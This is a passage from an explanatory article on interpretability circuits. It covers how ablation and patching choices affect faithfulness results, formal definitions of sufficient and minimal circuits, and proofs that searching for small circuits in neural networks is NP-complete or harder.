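‖C(x | outside = α) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that arises from some input z in Z.

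For a circuit to be patching-robust, its output must stay within the tolerance for each x in a finite reference set, whichever input z in Z supplies the activations outside the circuit. To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join two networks with separate inputs. The full model runs on z and supplies the outside activations, while the circuit runs on x. A verifier then tries to prove that no z in Z moves the circuit's output outside the tolerance. For their input-robust circuits, the input varies and the outside activations stay fixed.

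In the two-path example, the circuit containing only A is patching-robust on the reference inputs x = 0 and x = 1 when z ranges from 0 to 0.9. B then has the same range, so the sum stays below 1 for x = 0 and is always at least 1 for x = 1. If the range extends to z = 1, the circuit is no longer patching-robust, because B = 1 switches the output on for x = 0.

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in their four vision networks in three ways. The first search used zero ablation, the second used mean ablation with averages from 100 training images, and the third required a proof at every step. They then checked whether the circuits from the first two searches were patching-robust. The paper lists 13, 11 and 10 neurons in the MNIST network's layers, which adds up to 34, but elsewhere gives the total as 31.

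| Network | Components in the model | Zero ablation: size | Zero: robust | Mean ablation: size | Mean: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

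Between 33% and 63% of the zero- and mean-ablated circuits were robust, and neither ablation rule was consistently better. These percentages exclude circuits for which the verifier timed out (31% of cases for CIFAR-10 and 12% for MNIST). The certified circuits are all robust by construction, and on average they were about the same size as the others.

On MNIST the certified circuits were smaller than the zero-ablated ones, although they had to pass for a whole range of outside values. This is probably because those values came from slight variations of the same image, so the components outside the circuit still carried much of the information about it, whereas zero ablation removes all of it. If the region of allowed variations contained only the image itself, every outside component would have its normal value, and even the empty circuit would match the model. As the radius of the region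 grew from 0.005 to 0.05, the certified circuits grew from 11.3 to 23.2 neurons, and the share of zero-ablated circuits that were robust fell from 87% to 1.2%. A certificate for a small region therefore does not imply that the circuit would pass with values from a different image.

### How much the choice changes the results

In 2024 Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then retested the name-completion circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original study. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and replacing components at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions that the circuit specifies. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the scores substantially, and computing the averages from more prompts also raised them. Some combinations of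 these choices gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name.

Larger models show the same sensitivity. Bayat Makou and colleagues used resample ablation to find their 75 token-copying circuits. With resample ablation, the circuits from the three largest models, which have 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, averaged 88% to 96% accuracy. With zero ablation, their accuracy fell to 0.5% or less. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the collapse to the number of connections set to zero, between 71% and 95% of the total. Mean ablation gave accuracies between 14% and 68% across all five models. It was therefore harsher than resampling here, but Miller and colleagues found the opposite for a circuit that its discoverers had evaluated with mean ablation.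 Circuits may do best under the ablation method that researchers used to develop them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit depends on the whole estimation procedure as well as on the model. Some findings, however, hold when different values replace the removed components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its zero-ablation experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions about how consistent circuits are across examples and how specific they are to a task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they were to be backups, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with averages. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for other removed heads, scored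 between 0.94 and 0.97 across zeros, averages, resampled values and random noise.

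## How is finding a sufficient circuit stated as a search problem?

A faithfulness test checks a given circuit, but someone still has to find a circuit to test. Researchers often describe this search informally. In the blog post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Arcuschin and a co-author describe it roughly as finding the part of the model that is responsible for a task the model performs well. People can work from this description, but it doesn't define what counts as a correct answer. Without such a definition, nobody can prove that a search method always succeeds, or that every method must sometimes be slow.

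In computer science, a *computational problem* defines a task precisely by specifying what input the solver receives and what counts as a correct output. Some inputs may have no answer, so the problem also specifies what to return then, usually the symbol ⊥. For example, the input could be a road map, two towns and a distance, and the output a route between the towns no longer than that distance, or ⊥ if no such route exists. One particular input, such as a map of France with Paris, Lyon and 500 km, is an *instance* of the problem. An algorithm solves the problem only if it returns a correct output for every instance.

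Adolfi and colleagues write the search for a sufficient circuit in this form. Their basic version is Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit:

- **Input:** a feed-forward network M, an input vector x, and a whole number u no greater than |M|.
- **Output:** any circuit C with |C| ≤ u and C(x) = M(x), or ⊥ if M contains no such circuit.

The solver receives the whole network M, including every weight and bias, so the problem isn't difficult because of missing information. The vector x has one number for each input neuron. The problem is local because the circuit has to match the model only on x, and bounded because the circuit's size can be at most u. The size |M| is the number of neurons in the model, and |C| is the number in the circuit, both including the input and output neurons. The condition C(x) = M(x) is the sufficiency condition under zero ablation. If several circuits within the size limit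 meet this condition, any of them is a correct answer. The answer ⊥ is correct only if none does.

The two-path example has four neurons, so |M| = 4. For x = 1 and u = 3, the circuit with hidden neuron A and the circuit with hidden neuron B are both correct answers. For x = 1 and u = 2, the only candidate has no hidden neurons and outputs 0, which differs from the model's output, so the correct answer is ⊥. For x = 0 and u = 2, that candidate is correct because the model also outputs 0.

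### The size condition and the template

If there were no size limit u, or if u equalled |M|, the whole model M would be a correct answer to every instance, and an algorithm could return M without examining it. In an appendix, Adolfi and colleagues therefore assume that a circuit must be smaller than the model.

Under that assumption, some models have no sufficient circuit. Suppose the output neuron of the two-path example has a bias of −2 instead of −1. The model's outputs stay the same, because A + B − 2 is zero for x = 1 and the step function gives 1 at zero. But removing either hidden neuron makes the sum −1 and the output 0, so no circuit smaller than the model is sufficient for x = 1. Two networks can therefore behave identically but have different sufficient circuits.

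Besides limiting the total number of neurons, one can ask for the smallest circuit, or for a minimal one, from which nothing more can be removed. Adolfi and colleagues generate these variants from a template with slots for coverage, size and minimality:

| Slot | Choice | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | local | the input includes x, and C has to match M on x |
| Coverage | global | the input includes no x, and C has to match M on every possible input |
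| Size | bounded | the input includes u, C has at most u neurons, and ⊥ is a possible answer |
| Size | unbounded | C can have any size |
| Size | optimal | C has to be as small as any sufficient circuit in M |
| Minimality | minimal | no part of C can be removed without failure |
| Minimality | blank | no such requirement |

The smallest circuit is always minimal, so the last slot, for minimality, stays blank when the size is optimal. There are therefore five variants for each coverage, ten in total. The two unbounded variants with no minimality requirement can be solved by returning the whole model. Only the bounded variants include ⊥, because the whole model is a sufficient circuit and so the others always have an answer. In the appendix, the whole model doesn't count as a circuit, so ⊥ is a possible answer to every variant.

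Global coverage shortens the search problem's input, but it requires the circuit to match the model on every possible network input. A network with n input neurons, each 0 or 1, has 2ⁿ possible inputs. That is two inputs in the two-path example and more than a billion in a network with 30 input neurons.

The appendix adds limits on the number of layers and on the width of the widest layer, and variants that fix the size exactly. When the size is fixed at two hidden neurons, the only sufficient circuit on both inputs in the two-path example is the whole model. There is no minimal circuit of that size, because either neuron can be removed.

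### Decision, search, optimisation and counting

Searches that use the same condition can also return different kinds of output. The table gives the answers for the two-path example under zero ablation, when the circuit must match the model on both x = 0 and x = 1. The limit k counts only hidden neurons, and the whole model is allowed as an answer.

| Version | Output | Answer for the two-path example |
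|---|---|---|
| Decision | yes or no: does a sufficient circuit with at most k hidden neurons exist? | no for k = 0; yes for k = 1 and k = 2 |
| Search | one such circuit, or ⊥ | ⊥ for k = 0; {A} or {B} for k = 1; {A}, {B} or {A, B} for k = 2 |
| Optimisation | a sufficient circuit with as few hidden neurons as possible | {A} or {B}, with one hidden neuron |
| Counting | the number of sufficient circuits | three, of which two are minimal |

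An algorithm for the search version also answers the decision question, since it returns either a circuit or ⊥. Answering the decision question for k = 0, then k = 1 and so on until the answer is yes gives the size of the smallest circuit, though not the circuit itself. A count greater than zero also implies a yes, but it contains more information than the decision requires.

Adolfi and colleagues include counting because a search that relies on rules of thumb is more likely to find a suitable circuit when there are many of them. The number of sufficient circuits can be very large. If the two-path example had 30 hidden neurons identical to A instead of two, any non-empty set of them would be sufficient, so there would be 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 sufficient circuits, but only 30 minimal ones.

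### Four grades of minimality

In the two-path example, the minimal circuits are also the smallest, so it hardly matters which of the two a researcher asks for. In other networks the difference can be large. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, which apply to any faithfulness test. Let C be a circuit that passes the test:

- C is *quasi-minimal* if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail. Such a component is a breaking point.
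- C is *locally minimal* if every single component in it is a breaking point.
- C is *subset-minimal* if removing any non-empty set of components makes it fail.
- C is the *smallest* circuit if no passing circuit has fewer components. Several circuits can tie for this.

Hadad and colleagues require a circuit C to fail after the removal of any proper subset of C, which taken literally includes the empty set. Removing nothing leaves C, which passes, so no circuit could meet the definition. Adolfi and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying a non-empty set.

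Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a network built on exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕). The XOR of several zeros and ones is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. It follows that any value XORed with itself gives 0, and that XORing with 0 changes nothing. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

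The output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆. The nodes v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, and v₆ is always 0, so the model outputs v₁, which equals x₂. A removed node counts as 0, and a circuit passes the test if it outputs x₂ for all four combinations of inputs.

| Circuit | Strictest grade it meets | Why it meets no stricter grade |
|---|---|---|
| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆} | quasi-minimal | v₆ can be removed |
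| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | locally minimal | v₂ and v₃ can be removed together |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | locally minimal | v₂ and v₃ can be removed together |
| {v₂, v₄} | subset-minimal | {v₁} is smaller |
| {v₁} | smallest | |

The circuit {v₂, v₄} is sufficient because it outputs x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Keeping only v₂ gives x₁, keeping only v₄ gives x₁ ⊕ x₂, and removing both always gives 0, so no smaller part of this circuit is sufficient. But v₁ alone also outputs x₂, using one node instead of two.

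The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, which Hadad and colleagues use as an example of one that is quasi-minimal and nothing stricter, is also locally minimal. It is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ leaves an output of 0. Removing v₂ or v₃ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂, and removing v₄ or v₅ leaves x₁, so every node is a breaking point. The full set of six nodes and {v₁, v₆} are better examples, because v₆ can be dropped from either.

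The network is small enough to list all 64 circuits. Sixteen pass the test, and all sixteen are quasi-minimal. Only the eight without v₆ are locally minimal. Five are subset-minimal: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The smallest is {v₁}.

Two ReLU neurons can compute XOR, since x₁ ⊕ x₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) when both inputs are 0 or 1. The important feature is that components cancel, which Hadad and colleagues show can happen in a simpler network. Its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, which equals x, for x between 0 and 1, and a separate hidden node computes each of the three terms. Removing either the first or the third node gives 0, and removing the second gives 2x, so the whole model is locally minimal, although the third node alone is sufficient. Adding more cancelling pairs increases the size difference between these two circuits without limit. With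 50 pairs, the whole model is still locally minimal with 101 hidden nodes, while a single node is sufficient.

A circuit can be locally minimal without being subset-minimal because of cancellation, where adding a component makes a passing circuit fail. In the XOR network, {v₁} passes, {v₁, v₂} fails and {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes again. With a monotone test, adding components never turns a pass into a failure, so the two grades of minimality coincide. This is because a circuit that still passes after losing several components would also pass after losing only one of them, so it was not locally minimal.

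Even with a monotone test, a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose three hidden neurons P, Q and R each compute ReLU(x), and the output is the step function of 2P + Q + R − 2, with x equal to 0 or 1. All the weights are positive and the output is 0 whenever x = 0, so adding neurons can't make a passing circuit fail. The circuit {Q, R} is subset-minimal, but {P} also passes and is smaller.

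The grades differ in what a researcher can do with the result. As Adolfi and colleagues explain, the smallest circuit gives the shortest description of a part that suffices. In a minimal circuit, ablating any neuron breaks the behaviour. A quasi-minimal circuit guarantees this for only one known neuron and may contain any number of idle ones. Adolfi and colleagues therefore include the breaking point in the output of the corresponding problem, Unbounded Quasi-Minimal Local Sufficient Circuit:

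- **Input:** a feed-forward network M and an input vector x.
- **Output:** a circuit that is sufficient for x, together with one of its neurons, v, whose removal changes the circuit's output.

This problem needs no size limit, because the whole model is not an acceptable answer if it has enough redundancy. In the two-path example with x = 1, neither hidden neuron is a breaking point of the whole model, because either one is sufficient without the other, but A is a breaking point of the circuit {A}.

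The statement also omits ⊥. Adolfi and colleagues take for granted that removing all the neurons changes the output, and Hadad and colleagues explicitly assume that the empty circuit fails. This assumption can be false if only hidden neurons can be removed. In the two-path example with x = 0, all four circuits output 0, so no hidden neuron is a breaking point in any of them.

Informal uses of "minimal" can hide these differences. Wang and colleagues used three criteria for the name-completion circuit: faithfulness, completeness (the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task) and minimality. Arcuschin and a co-author found that a circuit can meet all three and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. Removing components even makes some incomplete circuits complete.

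### Forerunners in neuroscience

Researchers first posed these problems for brains. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) imagined an animal performing a task, such as recognising an odour, and an experimenter who can record, stimulate or silence any of its neurons. A fixed rule, the readout, classifies each attempt as correct or not. A *degenerate circuit* is a set of neurons that still produces the behaviour when all the others are silent. It is the biological counterpart of a sufficient circuit. Ramaswamy cites experiments in which animals could still perform a simple movement task without the motor cortex, and could still detect objects with their whiskers without the barrel cortex, which processes touch from them. Both results imply that a sufficient circuit exists outside a region researchers had considered crucial.

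Ramaswamy posed six problems. Three are to find a sufficient circuit of size k, a minimal sufficient circuit of size k, and the smallest sufficient circuit. For the first two, the answer can be that none exists. The other three concern sets of neurons that every sufficient circuit uses. Ramaswamy deliberately did not ask for a list of all sufficient circuits, because the list could be exponentially long and would then take too long to write out, even if the circuits were easy to find. Ramaswamy also defines a quasi-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues credit this notion to Adolfi and colleagues, who note the similarity to Ramaswamy's work.

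Ramaswamy's problem differs from the later ones mainly in how difficulty is measured. Ramaswamy counted experiments on an animal, each of which uses up some of its lifetime, whereas Adolfi and colleagues count steps of computation on a network whose weights are all known. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, covered both natural and artificial systems. Given a neural network, a stimulus, a behaviour and a way to run experiments, the task is to find a circuit that suffices to produce the behaviour in response to the stimulus. They proved that this remains hard even with a complete map of the network and full ability to observe and manipulate it.

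Both earlier papers modelled networks as general graphs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that results about such graphs cannot inform circuit discovery in artificial networks, so their problems take a multi-layer perceptron as input.

### What the interpreter still has to choose

To define the search precisely, someone must first decide what counts as a sufficient circuit. In the Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit problem, it is a set of neurons that reproduces the model's full output exactly on a single input when all other neurons are set to zero. Hadad and colleagues instead leave the choice of behaviour, units, inputs, outside values and tolerance to the user, who encodes these choices in the graph and the faithfulness test.

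Two researchers who make different choices are solving different problems, so their circuits can differ without either being wrong. This happens in the two-path example when the outside values change.

The choice of behaviour matters as much. Ramaswamy points out that a readout may ignore many aspects of what an animal does, and the resulting circuit then explains nothing about them. Similarly, a test that compares only two names in a language model's output ignores the rest of that output. Another choice is the tolerance, or how closely the circuit's output must match the model's. Adolfi and colleagues' problems with yes-or-no outputs do not include this choice, but they suggest allowing approximate outputs in future work, partly because this might make the search easier.

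Which circuit is smallest depends on whether size is measured in neurons or connections. One circuit can have fewer neurons than another but more connections.

None of these problems requires explaining what the components do. Researchers can interpret the parts of a circuit, but {A} is already a complete and correct answer for the two-path example.

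## How hard is the search?

The simplest way to find a sufficient circuit is to try every subset of the hidden neurons. The two-path example has only four such circuits, but each additional hidden neuron doubles the number. A network with 300 hidden neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ circuits, which is too many to try.

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. Adolfi and colleagues give the example of the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. There are more than 10²³ ways to connect twenty towns without a redundant link, yet a simple algorithm finds the shortest almost at once by repeatedly adding the shortest remaining link that does not close a loop. Circuit search might also have a fast algorithm, but complexity theory offers a way to argue that it does not.

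### Polynomial time and NP-completeness

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight, while an exponential function such as 2ⁿ doubles each time n increases by one. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves, and computer scientists usually consider these problems tractable.

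The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that one can check in polynomial time. An example is CLIQUE, the problem of deciding, given a social network and a number k, whether k people in the network all know each other. Lance Fortnow explains it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) as a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

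A *reduction* from one problem to another is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the second problem can then be used to solve the first quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. CLIQUE is NP-complete, and so are tens of thousands of other problems. If any one of them has a polynomial-time algorithm, they all do, and P = NP.

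The yes-or-no version of Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit is in NP because anyone given a circuit can quickly check it by counting its neurons and running it on x. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-hard by reducing CLIQUE to it. The reduction turns a social network into a neural network that has a small sufficient circuit exactly when the social network has a clique of the required size.

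### From cliques to circuits

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all know each other, and Dan knows only Cleo. The question is whether three of these people form a clique, so k = 3. The corresponding neural network has ten neurons in four layers:

- one input neuron, with x = 1
- four person neurons, each of which copies x
- four friendship neurons, each of which adds up the activations of the two people involved, with a bias of −1
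- one output neuron, which adds up the friendship neurons, with a bias of −2

All these connections have a weight of 1. The output neuron uses the step function from the paper's appendix, which gives 0 when the sum is exactly zero.

In the full model, every person neuron is 1, so every friendship neuron is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output sum is 4 − 2 = 2, so the model outputs 1, and a sufficient circuit must also output 1. That takes at least three active friendship neurons, because two give a sum of zero. A friendship neuron is active only if the circuit contains both people, since one person alone gives 1 − 1 = 0.

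The size limit is 8. The input and output neurons use up two of these places and leave six for the rest.

| People in the circuit | Friendships in the circuit | Neurons | Output sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | Ana–Ben, Ana–Cleo, Ben–Cleo | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana, Cleo, Dan | Ana–Cleo, Cleo–Dan | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| all four | Ana–Cleo, Ben–Cleo, Cleo–Dan | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| all four | all four | 10 | 2 | 1 |

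Only the circuit in the first row is both sufficient and within the limit. No other circuit could be both, because a circuit that keeps three friendships can include only three people, and three people have three friendships only if they are all friends. A circuit that keeps all four friendships can include only two people, who have at most one friendship between them.

If Ana and Ben stop being friends, the triangle disappears. The network then has nine neurons and an output sum of 3 − 2 = 1, so the model still outputs 1. But removing any hidden neuron now brings the sum to zero or less. The only sufficient circuit is the whole network, which exceeds the limit, so the correct answer is ⊥.

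The general construction works the same way, with one neuron for each person and one for each friendship, an output bias of −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1), and a size limit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2. Since k people have at most k(k − 1)/2 friendships among them, a circuit within the limit can reach an output of 1 only if it contains a clique of k people. For a clique of 300 Facebook users, the limit would be 45,152 neurons. Building the network takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for finding circuits would also let us find cliques, and therefore solve every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

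The proof needs a precaution that the paper does not mention, which is to count the friendships first. If there are fewer than k(k − 1)/2 in total, the model outputs 0, and the circuit with no hidden neurons matches it even though no clique exists. The output bias in the example also depends on the step function giving 0 at zero. If it gave 1, two friendships would be enough, and the bias would have to be −3.

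The problem is hard because of the choice of subset, and the input plays almost no part. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the problem would be just as hard if the network ignored its input altogether. In the example, 7 of the 256 possible circuits are sufficient and 4 of those are minimal, but only one is within the limit. A search that removed the Ana–Ben friendship first could never get below nine neurons.

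### One input or every input

The clique network also shows that the global version of the problem is NP-hard. Its single input neuron has only two values, and for x = 0 the model and all its circuits output 0, so a circuit that matches the model on the other value matches it on every input. With more input neurons, even checking a proposed circuit may take exponentially many runs. A single mismatch refutes the circuit, but there is no known short proof that no mismatch exists.

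The global problem is to decide whether there *exists* a circuit whose output equals the model's *for all* inputs. Problems of this form, in which the inner condition is quick to check, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is among the hardest in that class.

They reduce from minimum DNF tautology, a problem about logical formulas. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of terms joined by "or", where each term joins simple conditions by "and". It is a tautology if it is true for all values of its variables. For example, "p, or not p, or (q and r)" is a tautology, and it remains one without the third term. The problem is to decide whether some k terms of a given tautology form a tautology by themselves.

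The reduction builds a network that evaluates the formula. Each variable has an input neuron, a neuron that copies it and a neuron that negates it. Each term has a pair of neurons, and the output is 1 if any term is true. An extra gadget neuron lets the terms through, and it is active on every input only if the circuit keeps all the copying and negating neurons. Its bias must be negative, though the paper omits the minus sign. Because the formula is a tautology, the model always outputs 1. A global circuit can drop only terms, and it matches the model on every input exactly when the remaining terms form a tautology. With v variables, the size limit is 3v + 2k + 2.

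Because the local problem is in NP, one can translate it efficiently into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Programs for solving SAT are highly developed, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for circuit search. The global problem has no efficient translation into SAT unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ.

### Which restrictions help

A problem that is hard in general can be manageable if the exponential part of the work depends only on a quantity that stays small. Computer scientists call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in at most f(p) · nᶜ steps, where p is the small quantity, or parameter, f can grow arbitrarily fast, and the exponent c does not depend on p. Trying every group of k people out of n takes roughly nᵏ steps, which does not meet this definition with k as the parameter because the exponent grows with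 k.

With k as the parameter, CLIQUE is hard for a class called W[1], so it has no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm unless FPT = W[1]. The same reduction extends this result to circuit search. The network it builds always has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and weights of at most 1, while the largest bias, the size of the circuit and its width depend only on k. Keeping all of these small at once therefore does not make the search fixed-parameter tractable, for one input or for all of them, unless FPT = W[1].

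The problem is NP-complete even with only two hidden layers, so it is no easier for shallow networks. Knowing that the circuit is small, as the circuit hypothesis implies, doesn't help much either. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ circuits with exactly six of them. For any fixed circuit size, the number of candidates is polynomial in the number of neurons, but a network with 100,000 hidden neurons still has about a trillion times as many six-neuron circuits.

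Limiting the total number of neurons N makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, because there are at most 2ᴺ circuits to try and running each one takes polynomial time. The global version adds a factor for the number of possible inputs. Limiting depth and width together has the same effect, because their product limits N. However, this is still brute-force search. It would be feasible for the 31-neuron digit classifier that Hadad and colleagues searched, which has about two billion subsets of neurons, but not for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, which have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

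Adolfi and colleagues show that the patching version of the search, Bounded Local Circuit Patching, is also NP-complete. Under a similar assumption, neither a shallow network nor a small patched set makes it fixed-parameter tractable.

### Approximate answers and counting

A researcher might settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest. Ideally, a *polynomial-time approximation scheme* would find one within 10% of the smallest size, or 1%, or any other margin, with more computing time for smaller margins. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such scheme exists unless P = NP.

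The proof starts from the *vertex cover* problem. In a social network, a vertex cover is a set of people that includes at least one person from every friendship. In the corresponding neural network, a sufficient circuit has to keep the input neuron, the output neuron, two neurons for every friendship, and one neuron for each person in some vertex cover. With e friendships and a cover of k people, the circuit has 2e + k + 2 neurons. If nobody has more than B friends, the cover has at least e/B people, so it makes up a substantial part of the circuit. An efficient algorithm that got arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit would therefore also get arbitrarily close to the smallest cover, which earlier work had ruled out unless P = NP.

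This result is weaker than the word "inapproximable" suggests. If everyone has at least one friend, there are at most 2e people, so the whole network has at most 4e + 2 neurons, while the smallest circuit has at least 2e + 3. In these networks, returning the whole model therefore always gives a circuit less than twice the size of the smallest circuit. The proof does not settle whether some algorithm could guarantee a circuit at most twice the smallest size, or ten times, in every network.

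It does rule out an algorithm that always finds a circuit within a fixed number of neurons, say ten, of the smallest one. Ten neurons would be a negligible percentage of a large circuit, and one could find small circuits by trying every candidate, so combining the two methods would give an approximation scheme.

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three probabilistic compromises: algorithms that are wrong in only a small number of cases, algorithms that are right with high probability on every input, and algorithms that are always right and usually fast. They only sketch the proof, which rests on several further conjectures. For the first compromise, results of this kind usually allow polynomially many errors among the exponentially many instances of a given size, far fewer than 1% of them. The result would therefore not exclude an algorithm that failed on 1% of networks, which could be very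 useful.

Counting the suitable circuits would show how likely a rough search is to find one, but this is also hard. In the clique construction, each clique of size k corresponds to exactly one sufficient circuit within the limit. If Ana and Dan became friends, for example, there would be two triangles and two circuits with eight neurons. Counting circuits is therefore at least as hard as counting cliques, which is complete for the counting class #P. An algorithm that could count these circuits could also solve every problem in NP and in Σ₂ᵖ.

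The table gives the main results and the gaps that remain. "No scheme" means no approximation scheme unless P = NP.

| Task | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Get arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit | no scheme | no scheme |
| Count the sufficient circuits within a size limit | #P-complete | #P-hard |
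| Find a minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |

The open problem of finding a minimal circuit for one input matters most in practice, because researchers often want a circuit with no unnecessary components and have no particular size in mind. If the test is monotone, they can find one easily by removing neurons one at a time for as long as the circuit still passes. The problem is difficult when components cancel each other, as in the XOR network. Nobody has shown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find the components that cancel. However, counting the minimal circuits of any size is known to be #P-hard.

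### The assumptions behind the results

All of these hardness results are conditional. The basic ones assume that P ≠ NP, which was still unproved on 3 December 2026 (Computational Complexity). Basu and Sabin (2026) say in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, and that even a proof of P = NP might not supply an algorithm fast enough to use.

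Recent results have only slightly changed expert opinion on whether P ≠ NP. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that certain NP-complete problems require exponential time. NP-complete problems may still be intractable, because there is a wide gap between polynomial and exponential time. Both companies then proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the first result and raised it to 96% after the second.

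The fixed-parameter results need the stronger assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. Nobody has proved this assumption, and a proof would also establish P ≠ NP. The exponential time hypothesis implies that FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation of that hypothesis removed one of the main reasons for believing the assumption, without showing that it is false. The claim that small circuits in shallow networks are hard to find in the fixed-parameter sense is less secure than when Adolfi and colleagues published it in 2025. The NP-completeness of the search does not depend on this assumption.

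### Do the results apply to trained networks?

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds on every network, but the networks in the proof were designed to encode cliques, and training might never produce anything like them. SAT is also NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle large instances that arise in practice. A good worst-case guarantee may not make an algorithm competitive in practice, either. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm behind the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis will never outperform conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in SAT solvers.

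Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about the structure of trained networks to justify any other assumption. They accept that this structure, such as high redundancy, could make the search easier. But they think the evidence so far suggests the opposite, and that the worst case, according to experiments, may be a lower bound on the difficulty in practice.

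The cited experiments show that existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They do not establish that computational hardness is the cause, because a poorly designed method, an unsuitable measure or a model that has no small circuit for the behaviour would also explain the results. Separating these explanations would require trained networks in which the smallest circuit is known, and measurements of how the time to find it grows with network size.

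Complexity results describe only how search time grows with network size, and do not set a minimum time for any single network, such as GPT-2 small. They also concern multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as units. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results bear on transformers as well, because transformers contain such perceptrons. This is reasonable for searches over individual neurons, but less so for searches over whole heads and blocks, where there are far fewer units.

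The proofs also require an exact match, and allowing a tolerance might make the search easier. Relaxing a requirement can make a problem much easier in general. For example, linear programming takes polynomial time when the unknowns can be fractions, but it becomes NP-complete if they have to be 0 or 1.

Allowing a tolerance does not by itself remove the difficulty. Suppose the output neuron in the clique example reports its sum directly, without a step function, and the tolerance δ is 1. The model outputs 2, so a circuit passes if it outputs at least 1, which again requires three active friendships. The same adjustment works for any social network, with δ equal to the total number of friendships minus k(k − 1)/2. Any easier version of the problem would have to come from a particular range of tolerances, from averaging over a dataset or from the structure of real networks.

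### Does the local–global gap explain misleading circuits?

Some circuits match the model on the data used to find them but fail on other inputs. Anani and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations appeared faithful but did not generalise. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the difference between NP and Σ₂ᵖ partly explains such "interpretability illusions". Practical methods run in polynomial time and test a limited set of inputs, so they cannot achieve global faithfulness, and the circuits they return may be only locally faithful.

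The formal part of this argument is sound, provided that NP and Σ₂ᵖ differ. The argument is less convincing as an explanation of the failures, because a circuit can fail outside its test data even when the search is trivial. For example, the two-path circuit with only A matches the model at x = 0 and x = 1 but not at x = 0.7, although there were only four circuits to search. Complexity helps to explain why such failures are hard to rule out in large networks, but a narrow set of test inputs is enough to produce them.

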